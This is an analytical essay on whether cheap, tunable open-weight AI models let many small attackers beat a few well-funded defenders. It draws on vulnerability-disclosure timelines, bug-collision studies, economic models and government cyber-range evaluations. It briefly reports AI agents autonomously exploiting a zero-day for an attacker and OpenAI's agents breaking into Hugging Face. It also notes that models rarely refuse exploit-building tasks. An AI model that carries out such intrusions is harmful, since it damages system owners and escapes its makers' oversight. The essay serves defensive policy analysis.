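# Many small attackers against few large defenders when anyone can tune their own AI model

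## What is the claim, and what would show it to be true?

Much of computer security, the work of keeping intruders out of computer systems, concerns mistakes in software. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake that someone can use to break a program's security, and an exploit is a working way of doing so. Attackers and defenders look for the same flaws, often by the same methods. Until recently the search took rare skill and a lot of paid time, which favoured states, organised gangs and large companies. AI models now do a growing share of it. Some of them are open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Anyone can also fine-tune these models, which means training them further to adapt them to a task or change their behaviour, and the original maker has no say. The question is whether security still depends on which side has more money and skill, or whether the number of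 attackers has begun to matter more.

### From discovery to installation

Several people handle a software flaw before it stops being dangerous. The usual account divides this process into six stages, as in CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*. CERT/CC is a centre that relays reports between the people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. A flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites, went through these stages in late 2025, and React (2025) gives the dates.

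| Stage | Who acts | The React flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The finder | On or before 29 November 2025 |
| Reporting | The finder, to the software's maker | 29 November |
| Validation and prioritisation | The maker | 30 November |
| Remediation (making a fix) | The maker | 1 December |
| Public awareness | The maker, sometimes with the finder | 3 December |
| Deployment (installing the fix) | Each organisation that runs the software | From 3 December, at its own pace |

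The finder sent the report through a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Triage, which means checking which reports are real and deciding which to fix first, took about a day. On 3 December the flaw also received a CVE, an entry in the public register of known vulnerabilities.

Four days passed between the report and the published fix. The maker cannot complete the last stage, because only the organisations that run the software can install the fix, and a popular product has many of them. The patch gap is the time between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its fix on the systems at risk. It therefore varies between organisations, and was short for a company that updated on 3 December and long for one that waited until the new year.

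Attackers took advantage of that gap almost at once. Paganini's *AWS* (2025) reports that Amazon's security staff saw several China-linked groups using the React flaw within hours of its disclosure. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) reports that a working exploit was freely available by the next afternoon, and that on 5 December the US cyber security agency CISA listed the flaw as a known exploited vulnerability (KEV), which means there is evidence of real attacks. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), a case study from Japan's incident response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes an attack on one victim's server. The first intruder got in on the afternoon of 5 December. The owner found out on the evening of 7 December, after a user noticed that the website had been altered, and by then several unrelated attackers had installed software on the same machine.

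These were n-day attacks, which use a flaw after it has become public. A zero-day attack uses a flaw the maker doesn't yet know about. In September 2026 an attacker with suspected links to China gave a list of targets to a set of AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks by using software tools. The agents found an unknown flaw in a medical imaging program and exploited it in about 11 minutes (The Hacker News, *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day*, 2026). In this case the attack came first and the defenders' stages followed, with CISA adding the flaw to its catalogue on 23 November, about eleven weeks later.

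An attacker can also get ahead after a flaw is reported but before it is fixed. Makers normally keep a report secret until the fix is ready, which works only if outsiders cannot guess what the report is about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from a rough idea of its subject, before the fix was public. Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, has reported that someone tried to exploit flaws in the web language PHP on 17 October 2026, four days before they were disclosed. The date alone does not show how the attacker knew about them. The attacker may have found them independently, which is called a bug collision when two or more parties discover the same vulnerability, or may have learned of them through a leak.

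Publishing the fix then gives attackers another opportunity, since anyone who studies it can learn what was broken. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google has found an AI system built to analyse security fixes and produce exploits from them. The attacker needs to be faster than the defender at only one of these points.

### When skilled people were the limit

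Attackers were studying fixes and racing administrators long before AI could help. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that attackers were held back by a shortage of trained people, not of targets. An attack needed human judgement at many steps, from choosing the victim to moving around inside an unfamiliar network. Many people who could have done this took well-paid software jobs instead, and the prospect of prison deterred others. A firm with poor security could therefore reasonably bet that no competent attacker would bother with it.

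*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the same world from the attacker's side. Someone with expert skills could spend months on a few valuable targets or run a generic automated tool against thousands, but could not tailor an attack to each one. The paper uses the term "resource asymmetry" for defenders' assumption that attackers lack the resources to get through several layers of protection everywhere. More broadly, the term covers any situation in which the side with more money, skill and computing power has the advantage, whether that side is attacking or defending.

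Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, has given the fullest account of why this arrangement was fairly stable. Martin (2025), in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, starts from the fact that cyberspace has seen plenty of harm but not the catastrophes officials used to predict. The complete essay, the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, gives three reasons. First, people do not entrust human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, the disruption was enormous, but every plane in the air landed safely. Second, defenders can use the same tools as attackers. For example, attackers scan the internet for unprotected machines to break into, and defenders run the same scans to warn the owners. Third, only a few highly capable actors have the most destructive tools.

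That last reason bears most directly on the number of attackers. Operations such as Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme that came to light in 2010, took years of preparation, skilled staff, covert infrastructure and some luck. The few states able to mount them also had much to lose, so they showed some restraint. Martin thinks this is the part of the equilibrium that is now weakening. AI lowers the cost and difficulty of attacks, and he doubts that the calculations which restrain Russia or China would restrain, say, a nihilistic terrorist group. He points to Pegasus, which gave a wide range of buyers spyware of a quality that was once normal only for leading states.

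But in Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025), an interview from the same month, Martin says that AI offers no "magic new tools" and that he expects defenders to benefit greatly from it. He also worries more about who gets powerful capabilities than about how many people do, so a single reckless group would be enough to justify his worry.

### From scarce skill to large numbers

The claim goes further than Martin does. If anyone can run and tune a capable model, the number of attackers may come to matter more than the resources each one has. This would be a numbers asymmetry, in which one side's advantage comes from how many independent actors it has.

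The argument for the claim is mostly economic. An attempt is worth making when the chance of success multiplied by the payoff exceeds the cost, or *p* × *V* > *c*. When an attempt took weeks of an expert's time, *c* was high, so *p* had to be high or *V* very large. In *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements, Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) put the price of running a full multi-step attack at $5,000–10,000 on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, then the most expensive option, and at as little as $50–100 on cheap models. If a break-in is worth $20,000, an attacker paying $10,000 per attempt must succeed half the time to break even, while one paying $100 needs to succeed only once in 200 attempts. Zhuo and colleagues likewise argue that a clumsy attacker who nearly always fails can still make a profit, and that small or obscure targets that used to be too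 much trouble become worth attacking.

A model's price doesn't show how often its attacks succeed. The bulletin's cost estimate assumes about 100 million tokens, the units of text in which providers bill. The UK's AI Security Institute gave each model that many tokens per attempt in a cyber range, a simulated network used to test how far an attacker or a model can get, and some models got much further than others. A model at a hundredth of the price is better value only if it succeeds more than a hundredth as often, and against some targets it may never succeed.

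A company that sells access to its model can watch for abuse and close accounts, however low its prices. But attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines work offline and outside any oversight, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*. How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones therefore matters a great deal, and that gap keeps changing.

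The claim that AI helps many small attackers against few large defenders is separate from the claim that AI favours attack. The second claim is about the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with what a defender must spend to prevent it. Aldasoro and colleagues see reason to fear that AI tips this balance towards attackers, because a defender must protect every system continuously and an attacker needs only one way in. The Georgetown research centre CSET reviewed the arguments on both sides and found no single answer. Even a firm answer would not settle whether small attackers gain from their numbers. If AI helped one rich intelligence service far more than it helped ten thousand amateurs, attack would gain on defence, but resources would matter more than before.

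The picture of many small attackers facing a few large defenders fits the companies that make widely used software and run the big cloud platforms, but not the organisations that use their products. Those organisations are numerous, mostly not large, and must install the fixes themselves. Murphy and Stone cite a projection of $213 billion in worldwide security spending for 2025 and add that the money is very unevenly spread. They call the firms at the bottom, with old software, few security staff and slow patching, trailing-edge organisations. For those firms, the contest may be between one small attacker and one small defender, repeated many times.

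### What "numbers" can mean

"More attackers" can refer to at least four quantities, and evidence about one often gets passed off as evidence about another.

The simplest measure is the number of attackers, counting a gang or a state unit as one if its members work together. Another is the number of agents running. The September 2026 campaign had a single operator, who supplied the targets and the goal and let the agents choose their own next steps. A hundred operators with one agent each could look much the same to a victim as one operator with a hundred agents, but only the hundred operators would be a numbers asymmetry.

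Defenders' logs mostly record attempts per target. JPCERT/CC found suspicious requests from more than 100 internet addresses on that one Japanese server over three days. The centre took this as a sign that more attackers may have been involved than it could identify. That is a fair inference, but one person can use many addresses, so 100 addresses do not necessarily mean 100 attackers.

The remaining quantity is the number of distinct flaws that attackers hold. It doesn't necessarily grow with the number of people searching, because a thousand people running the same model may keep finding the same flaws. It can also grow through the work of a single company. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes one that spent $1.2 million and had 948 working exploits in a little over a day, at roughly $1,270 each. A rich actor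 can buy agents, attempts and flaws in bulk, so only a rise in the number of independent people would be the kind of change the claim describes. That rise is also the hardest of the four to observe.

### What the claim predicts

If numbers now matter more than resources, there should be more separate attackers, but an increase alone would not show that AI caused it. ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups* attributes much of the recent growth in ransomware groups, which lock or steal data and demand payment, to ready-made services that newcomers can rent. These services lower the skill needed to enter the trade with or without AI. Bengio and colleagues say that a rise in recorded attacks may reflect better detection, and they consider AI's effect on the frequency of attacks unknown. A convincing case would need evidence of newcomers whose attacks depended on models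 they ran themselves.

The claim also implies that attackers exploit more distinct flaws, which does not necessarily happen when the number of attackers grows. A panellist in the Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* describes how ransomware gangs all use the same easy exploit, run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks and then go quiet until the next exploit appears. If new attackers only do the same, they will mostly compete for the same victims. If the claim is true, the catalogues of exploited flaws should therefore show a greater variety of flaws as well as more activity.

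If the claim is true, defenders should be falling behind even as their budgets grow. The Golden Gate Institute judges that the world spends considerably more on defence than on attack, so if total resources decided the outcome, defenders should be keeping up. It also lists several limits on attackers: each extra attempt raises the risk of discovery, good targets run out, and automating one step of an attack moves the bottleneck to a step that still needs people, such as laundering the proceeds. Defenders can test software before release, when no attacker has seen it. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a joint statement by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, but also urges defenders to use AI to find flaws earlier and respond faster.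 The prediction that defenders are falling behind fails if larger budgets shorten the patch gap by as much as attackers speed up.

Finally, if the attackers' advantage really comes from their numbers, extra money should help them little. A group with a hundred times the budget should do only slightly better than a person with a downloaded model and a rented computer. This is the most demanding prediction and probably the most informative, because the other three could all come true simply because wealthy attackers had become more active. The 948 exploits are early evidence against it, since $1.2 million is trivial for a state and out of reach for most individuals. They do not refute it, because having an exploit is not the same as carrying out a successful attack, and a small attacker may need only a few that work.

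## When can many small searchers beat one large one?

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson calculated in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) how little a small attacker may need when one flaw is enough to get in.

### A part-time attacker and a government

Anderson supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. A tester would therefore find some bug about every thousand hours. In his example, the attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants a list of informers from a British Army computer. Paddy has a day job, so he can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian, who has to stop him, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

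After a year Paddy has found one bug, and Brian has a 1% chance of having found the same one. At one bug per thousand hours, Brian's ten million hours yield 10,000 of the million bugs. Anderson writes that Brian has found 100,000 and so has a 10% chance, but that would take 100 million hours. The error understates Anderson's case, because Brian's chance is only 1% even with ten thousand times as many hours as Paddy. His chance is so low because he must have found the particular bug Paddy found, while Paddy can use any bug. If testers come across bugs at random, Brian would need nearly 700 million hours for an even chance of having found Paddy's.

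Anderson considers three things that could help the defender. First, a single fix may remove a large class of bugs at once. Second, designers could make the part of the system that security depends on small enough to check completely, though he thought commercial pressure made this unlikely. Third, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy, the attacker in his example, would then find one of these about once a century, so Anderson has him recruit 100 volunteers or, more realistically, swap information with other groups on a grey market.

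Each of a hundred volunteers has about a 1% chance of finding a security bug in a year. Together they find one bug a year on average, with about a 63% chance that at least one of them succeeds. But a single organisation that put in the same 100,000 hours would do as well, since only total hours count in Anderson's model. A volunteer who finds a bug also has to pass it to Paddy. A hundred strangers with their own aims would give the Army a hundred potential attackers to worry about, without necessarily bringing anyone closer to the list of informers.

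### One hundred searchers with one flaw or a hundred

Suppose again that every bug is useful, and that a hundred people each search for 1,000 hours and find one. If they search independently among a million bugs, they will almost certainly find 100 different ones. Brian has found 1% of the million, so on average he knows one of theirs and the other 99 remain usable. If all hundred people instead run the same model in the same way and find the same bug, they have only that one, and there is a 99% chance that Brian hasn't found it.

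The difference hardly affects whether someone gets past Brian, because even a lone searcher nearly always succeeds, but it matters a great deal against a defender who has found most of the flaws.

| Share of flaws the defender has found | Chance that one searcher has a usable flaw | Chance that 100 searchers with independent finds have at least one | Chance if all 100 find the same flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
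| 1% | 99% | Almost 100% | 99% |
| 90% | 10% | More than 99.9% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% | 63% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 10% | 0.1% |

A defender who has found 90% of the flaws will block a lone searcher nine times in ten, but will almost never block all of a hundred independent searchers. Having many searchers therefore helps attackers most against good defenders, provided the searchers find different flaws. If they all find the same flaw, 99 of the 100 add no new way in. They can still use the flaw against more victims, so the number of attacks may rise, but a single fix stops all these attacks wherever people install it.

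Real groups would fall in between. If a hundred searchers found only 20 different flaws between them, the chance that at least one was unknown to the defender would be 88% if the defender knew 90% of all the flaws, and 18% if it knew 99%.

Shared base models could cancel the attackers' advantage in numbers. Fine-tuned copies of one open-weight model start from the same parameters, so they may well find and miss the same flaws. The defender can download that model too. The table treats the defender's finds as unrelated to the attackers', which overstates the attackers' chances if both sides use the same model, because the defender is most likely to have already fixed the flaw that the model finds most easily. A hundred attackers could then find no unfixed flaws. Tuning would help them only if it changed which flaws their models find.

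### How often people found the same flaw

Well before AI agents joined the search for software flaws, researchers measured bug collisions, in which different people find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US research institute RAND, examined a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. The median share of the underlying flaws that other people had found and made public was 5.76% over a year and 0.87% over 90 days. Treating the full 14 years as one period gave 40%. The exploits stayed usable for 6.9 years on average.

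In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found higher rates using a different kind of record. Of more than 2,600 reported flaws, most of them serious, 12.7% had come from at least two separate finders. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser (195 of 1,798), 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android (77 of 352), but only 2 of 57 for OpenSSL, a widely used library of encryption code. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat finds came within a month of the first report.

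Ablon and Bogart compared one group's secret stock with the flaws that later became public, while Herr and colleagues looked at people who reported flaws in the same product, mostly in the short period before those flaws became public. Ablon and Bogart suggest that people who build private exploits look for different flaws and use different techniques than people who publish. Neither study could count a flaw that a second person found and kept secret, so the true rates of rediscovery may be higher.

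In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in the first version of Herr and colleagues' paper soon after it appeared. The revised version removed duplicates that Google's automated testing system had generated by itself and repeat reports from the same person, and the rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points. It kept cases in which Google's system and an outsider had found the same flaw. Herr and colleagues remark that many repeat finds come from people using similar or identical tools, and that attackers are more likely to use a tool that is widely available. An open-weight model is a widely available tool.

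Most of these rates are far above the 1% in Anderson's example. Either the real stock of flaws is smaller than he supposed, or people tend to search in the same places. Even so, nearly four in five of the Android flaws and almost nine in ten of the Chrome flaws had only one recorded finder. Human researchers therefore came closer to searching independently than to all finding the same flaw. But they differed in training, tools and habits, and a hundred copies of one model may not. If overlap has grown since, a larger share of bug bounty reports should be duplicates.

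### When both sides search more

In the examples so far, only the number of attackers changed. AI helps defenders search as well, and Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, examine what happens when both sides increase their efforts together. Let *N* be the number of flaws in the software, *A* the number the attacker finds and *D* the number the defender finds. If the two sets of finds are unrelated, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

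*S* = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

The formula holds until one side has found everything. While *D* is small, the term in brackets is close to one, and the defender has missed nearly every flaw the attacker finds. As *D* approaches *N*, that term approaches zero, and the attacker's further searching finds almost nothing the defender hasn't already found. If software has ten flaws and two equally matched sides each find one, the attacker expects 0.9 zero-days. This rises to 2.5 when each finds five, falls back to 0.9 when each finds nine, and reaches zero when each finds all ten.

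Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. Their plain-language article in War on the Rocks describes it as an effect of growing numbers of things such as flaws found or weapons deployed. They don't count independent attackers, so their result cannot by itself settle whether a numbers asymmetry exists.

The same pattern appears when the defender is much larger. If the ratio between the two sides stays fixed, the attacker does best when the defender has found half the flaws. In Anderson's example, with its arithmetic corrected, Brian starts with 10,000 of the one million flaws and Paddy with one, which Brian has almost certainly missed. If AI made both of them 50 times as productive, Brian would know 500,000 flaws and Paddy 50, of which 25 would be usable. At 100 times, Brian would know all one million, so Paddy would have no usable flaws.

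That sudden collapse depends on Brian never spending time on flaws he has already found. If he instead rediscovers old ones at random, Paddy's total peaks at about 37 usable flaws when both are 100 times as productive, and drops to about three at 500 times. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that diminishing returns did not remove the basic pattern. Improving search for both sides could thus make a small attacker far more dangerous for a while and then almost harmless. Nobody can tell which stage the world is in without knowing how many flaws there are, and the undiscovered ones can't be counted.

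Ablon and Bogart point out that low collision rates could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find. If flaws are plentiful, the defender is a long way from finding most of them.

The model also has a fixed stock of flaws, whereas real software makers keep adding code that can contain new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore say the outcome is good for defenders only if they find a large majority of the flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear. Whether the stock is actually shrinking has to be judged from counts of known flaws.

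The result also depends on the two sides growing together. The model treats everyone with an interest in fixing the software as one defender, and it assumes a single attacker. If more attackers join with their own finds while the defenders' effort stays the same, *A* rises but *D* does not, and the attackers' total keeps rising with no turning point.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that a flaw stops being useful once the defender has found it. The attacks on the React flaw began after its maker had published a fix. If an organisation never installs fixes, attackers can still use every flaw the defenders find, and each published fix may even show them one they had missed. Software makers could therefore find nearly every flaw in their products while their slowest customers became less safe. Missile defence, another case in Garfinkel and Dafoe's paper, is a better comparison for these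 customers. Every interceptor has some chance of missing, so if both sides double their missiles, twice as many get through. In the same way, if each fix fails to reach 5% of machines, twice as many fixes leave twice as many openings.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also considered how much the attacker's and defender's finds overlap. More overlap favours the defender, and they thought highly optimised search tools might overlap more than people working in their own ways. They therefore judged the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because greater productivity might help the attacker at first while greater overlap helped the defender.

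### Why most weak targets go unattacked

Finding a flaw helps a criminal only if exploiting it is profitable. Murphy and Stone find that attackers are scarcer than usable flaws, and as long as that is true, finding more flaws won't necessarily lead to more attacks.

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research explains the shortfall through the economics of crime. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016), he argues that to profit overall, an attacker needs either a method whose cost hardly grows with the number of victims or a cheap way of finding the victims worth attacking. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), another Microsoft study, gives the example of a bank account that someone could get into by knowing the name of the owner's dog. The trick may work now and then, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost more than it brought in.

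Suppose that a flaw leaves a million small firms open to attack, and that one in a thousand has something worth $20,000 to a thief, who cannot tell which. Breaking into a firm is then worth $20 on average. If each attempt costs $100, the thief loses an average of $80 per firm even if every break-in succeeds, so attacking them doesn't pay. If the cost falls to $10, it pays to attack all million firms, even though the thief's skill and the firms' defences haven't changed.

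Another Microsoft paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, adds that attackers who spend effort on each victim reach far fewer people, so they need victims who are visibly worth much more than average. A small firm with nothing obviously valuable is safe from them and needs protection only against generic attacks sent to everyone.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that cheap agents end this protection, in part by making it profitable to attack software with few users. Developing an exploit costs about the same whether a program has a hundred users or a hundred million, so attackers have preferred popular programs. Suppose that each organisation using a program is worth $50 to an attacker on average. An attacker who spends $50,000 developing an exploit then needs a thousand such organisations to break even. At $1,270, the average cost in the run that produced 948 Linux exploits,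 the attacker needs only 26 organisations.

They expect a similar change after the break-in. Criminals have tended to use the same form of extortion on everyone, because working out what would hurt each victim most took a person's time. An agent could work this out from each victim's files, which would give a mass attack some of the precision of a targeted one.

This cost argument depends on who the attacker is. Zhuo and colleagues assume a technically skilled attacker who mainly lacks labour, which fits a small professional gang better than a beginner with a downloaded model. Some limits on crime also remain even when agents are cheap. Herley observes in a lecture summary that competition for the same victims lowers the return for each attacker. The average attacker could earn less even as more firms became worth attacking.

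### Can one large searcher buy the same advantage?

An organisation that buys many agents can give each one a different part of the program to search, so for the same money it should find more distinct flaws than a hundred strangers who don't know what the others are doing. The advantage of having many searchers might then be one that a large organisation can buy.

Resources also help when an attack needs more than one flaw. Herr and colleagues note that an intelligence agency can combine several weak flaws into a working exploit, while a less capable group may have to wait for a flaw that works by itself. Three hundred amateurs who each hold one piece of a three-part attack cannot carry it out unless they trade pieces, which was the purpose of Anderson's grey market.

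*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) suggests, in partial reply, that some capabilities may favour offence so strongly that a defender with better models and many more copies of them still cannot keep up. A small attacker would then keep its advantage over a rich defender, as in Anderson's example, but a rich attacker would have the same advantage on a larger scale.

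A crowd therefore has an edge in finding flaws only if its members search in ways a single organisation would not think of, and even then it gains little once the defender has found nearly all the flaws. Its members' motives may give it a stronger advantage. A state that can run a million agents has little reason to rob a dental practice, however much money it has, but a small criminal may have a reason to.

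There is some historical reason to expect defenders to catch up. RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026), a guest commentary by Aybars Tuncdogan for the London defence institute, recalls the alarm in the 2000s over easy-to-use tools that automated parts of hacking. Attackers and serious defenders both adopted the tools, which became standard, and human skill still mattered. Tuncdogan expects the same to happen with AI and thinks the main danger is in the period before defenders adapt. Defenders have already started using AI, and a preview version of Claude Mythos reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in Firefox.

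The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Zhuo and colleagues point out that earlier automated tools followed preset rules and exploited known flaws, whereas agents can adapt to unfamiliar systems. Second, Tuncdogan's history is about defenders who took testing seriously. An organisation that lags in security may never have used the older tools, and its dangerous transition could last as long as it keeps running its old software.

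*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a CSET survey, finds no single answer on whether AI favours offence or defence. It collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, adds 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, and considers how different degrees of AI progress would affect each. The arguments for attackers include Anderson's point that they need only one success. The arguments for defenders include the opposing point that attackers must get through every layer of defence. They also include the claim that defenders outnumber attackers, which reverses the usual picture of many small attackers facing a few large defenders.

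Lohn calls these assessments preliminary and doubts that a single offence-defence balance would be useful even if someone could define it. Much of the difficulty is measurement. In earlier work that Lohn cites, published cost estimates for offensive operations differed by a factor of a million, so any general claim about how much attack or defence a dollar buys has weak support.

According to CSET's summary, defenders could slow intruders down and gain more from AI than attackers do if AI reliably did the security work that now overwhelms them and they kept pace with the faster discovery of flaws. Their success might also keep AI from drawing in new attackers, so the number of attackers depends partly on how well defenders do.

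## Is everyone tuning their own model, and does it matter?

The argument that many small attackers can now beat a few well-resourced defenders depends on a small attacker being able to get a useful model and run it where its maker can't interfere. Researchers have measured the quality of open-weight models fairly well but know much less about what people do with private copies.

### How good are the models anyone can download?

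The most direct measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI looked for older closed models that performed about as well as two open-weight models from Chinese companies, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The maker of a closed model keeps its parameters private and only sells access.

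Part of the comparison used 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding flaws, attacking websites and breaking codes. The easiest 18 suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest eight normally require more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months earlier at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

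The open models did less well on AISI's cyber range, a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. The institute concluded from these results that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

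V4-Pro was further behind on the range than that conclusion suggests. It didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the strongest models for this work. V4-Pro was also by far the cheapest model in the comparison.

| Open model | Equal on the 70 tasks | Result on the range | Cost of a range run (closed models: about $85) | Cost per task that both models always solved |
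|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older | About $46 | $6.12, against $15.17 for Opus 4.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older | $1.19 | $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5 |

A run with V4-Pro cost about a seventieth as much as one with a closed model, but the attack was weaker. GLM-5.2 came closer to the closed models' performance and cost a little over half as much as they did. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model since then, is half the price of Claude Opus 5.5 and the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. So the models with very low prices are some way behind the best open ones. AISI based its costs on the makers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so an attacker's real costs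 could differ.

The range was also easier than a real network. It had no active defenders or defensive software, models faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, and each run began with the attacker already inside. AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence than those from the 70 tasks because it has fewer ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. But AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Its figures describe these models roughly as their makers released them, without any gains from tuning.

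Other measurements give similar results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used different tests, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also puts that model's cyber skills level with Opus 4.6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a 6-7 month lag for a newer model, GLM-5.3, on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability at four months since January 2026, so open models may be slightly further behind in hacking than in general ability.

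In July AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the leap that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made that spring. The next candidate was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found that K3 reached step 17 of the same range on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. K3 finished the whole attack in one run out of ten, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. The institutes also gave K3 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine and asked it to build exploits. It never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* attributes the remaining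 gap less to missing knowledge than to unreliability over long operations.

Moonshot's next model narrowed that gap considerably. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, reports that the two models did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither completed the institute's hardest range. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's parameters in November. AISI concludes that the lag has stayed roughly the same while freely available models have become more skilled.

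A steady lag helps only the defenders who use it to improve. A company that updates its defences every few months gets about as much warning of each new capability as before, but a trailing-edge organisation that changes nothing for three years will face all of those capabilities with the same software.

### What a private copy changes

People often fail to distinguish three effects of having one's own copy of a model. Tuning may make the model more skilled, someone may change it so that it stops refusing requests, and its maker can no longer see or stop what people do with it.

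The best evidence that further training adds hacking skill comes from Moonshot, which made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more training (Moonshot AI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports Moonshot's results on its own test of exploiting real flaws. K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%. A version that Moonshot trained without first removing material about cyberattacks solved 90.5%.

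Those are large gains, but a well-funded company made them with a great deal of computing power and training that covered hundreds of subjects, so they are a poor guide to what one person with a small budget could add to a model. If anything, they favour the side with more resources. Moonshot's decision to hold back some of the skill made little difference to what attackers can get, because by its own count DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%.

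Refusals matter less for hacking than one might expect, because the models seldom refuse hacking tasks. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests, and it refused most of them. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that had no stated bad purpose. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it in the joint British and American test either. V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow tasks, but this hardly affected the results. The models probably refuse so little because a company testing its own software asks for much the same things as a thief. Someone who openly asks for help with a fraud may need a modified model, but a technical task often doesn't require one. Removing a model's refusals also doesn't improve its hacking ability.

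A company that runs its model as a service can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also update the safety filters or shut the model down, as Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. It can do none of this to a copy that someone has downloaded. If a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the maker of a closed model can change it for every customer at once, while the maker of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

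Much of what outsiders know about criminals' use of AI comes from companies that caught customers misusing their services. Those companies have no records of models run on someone else's machine, so the known cases probably understate the use of private models, and nobody can tell from the companies' records by how much.

Defenders also benefit from not depending on a model's maker. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The AI safety researcher Henry Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't. Both could be right, since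 most hospitals lack the AI engineers that Hugging Face has.

### How many modified models are there?

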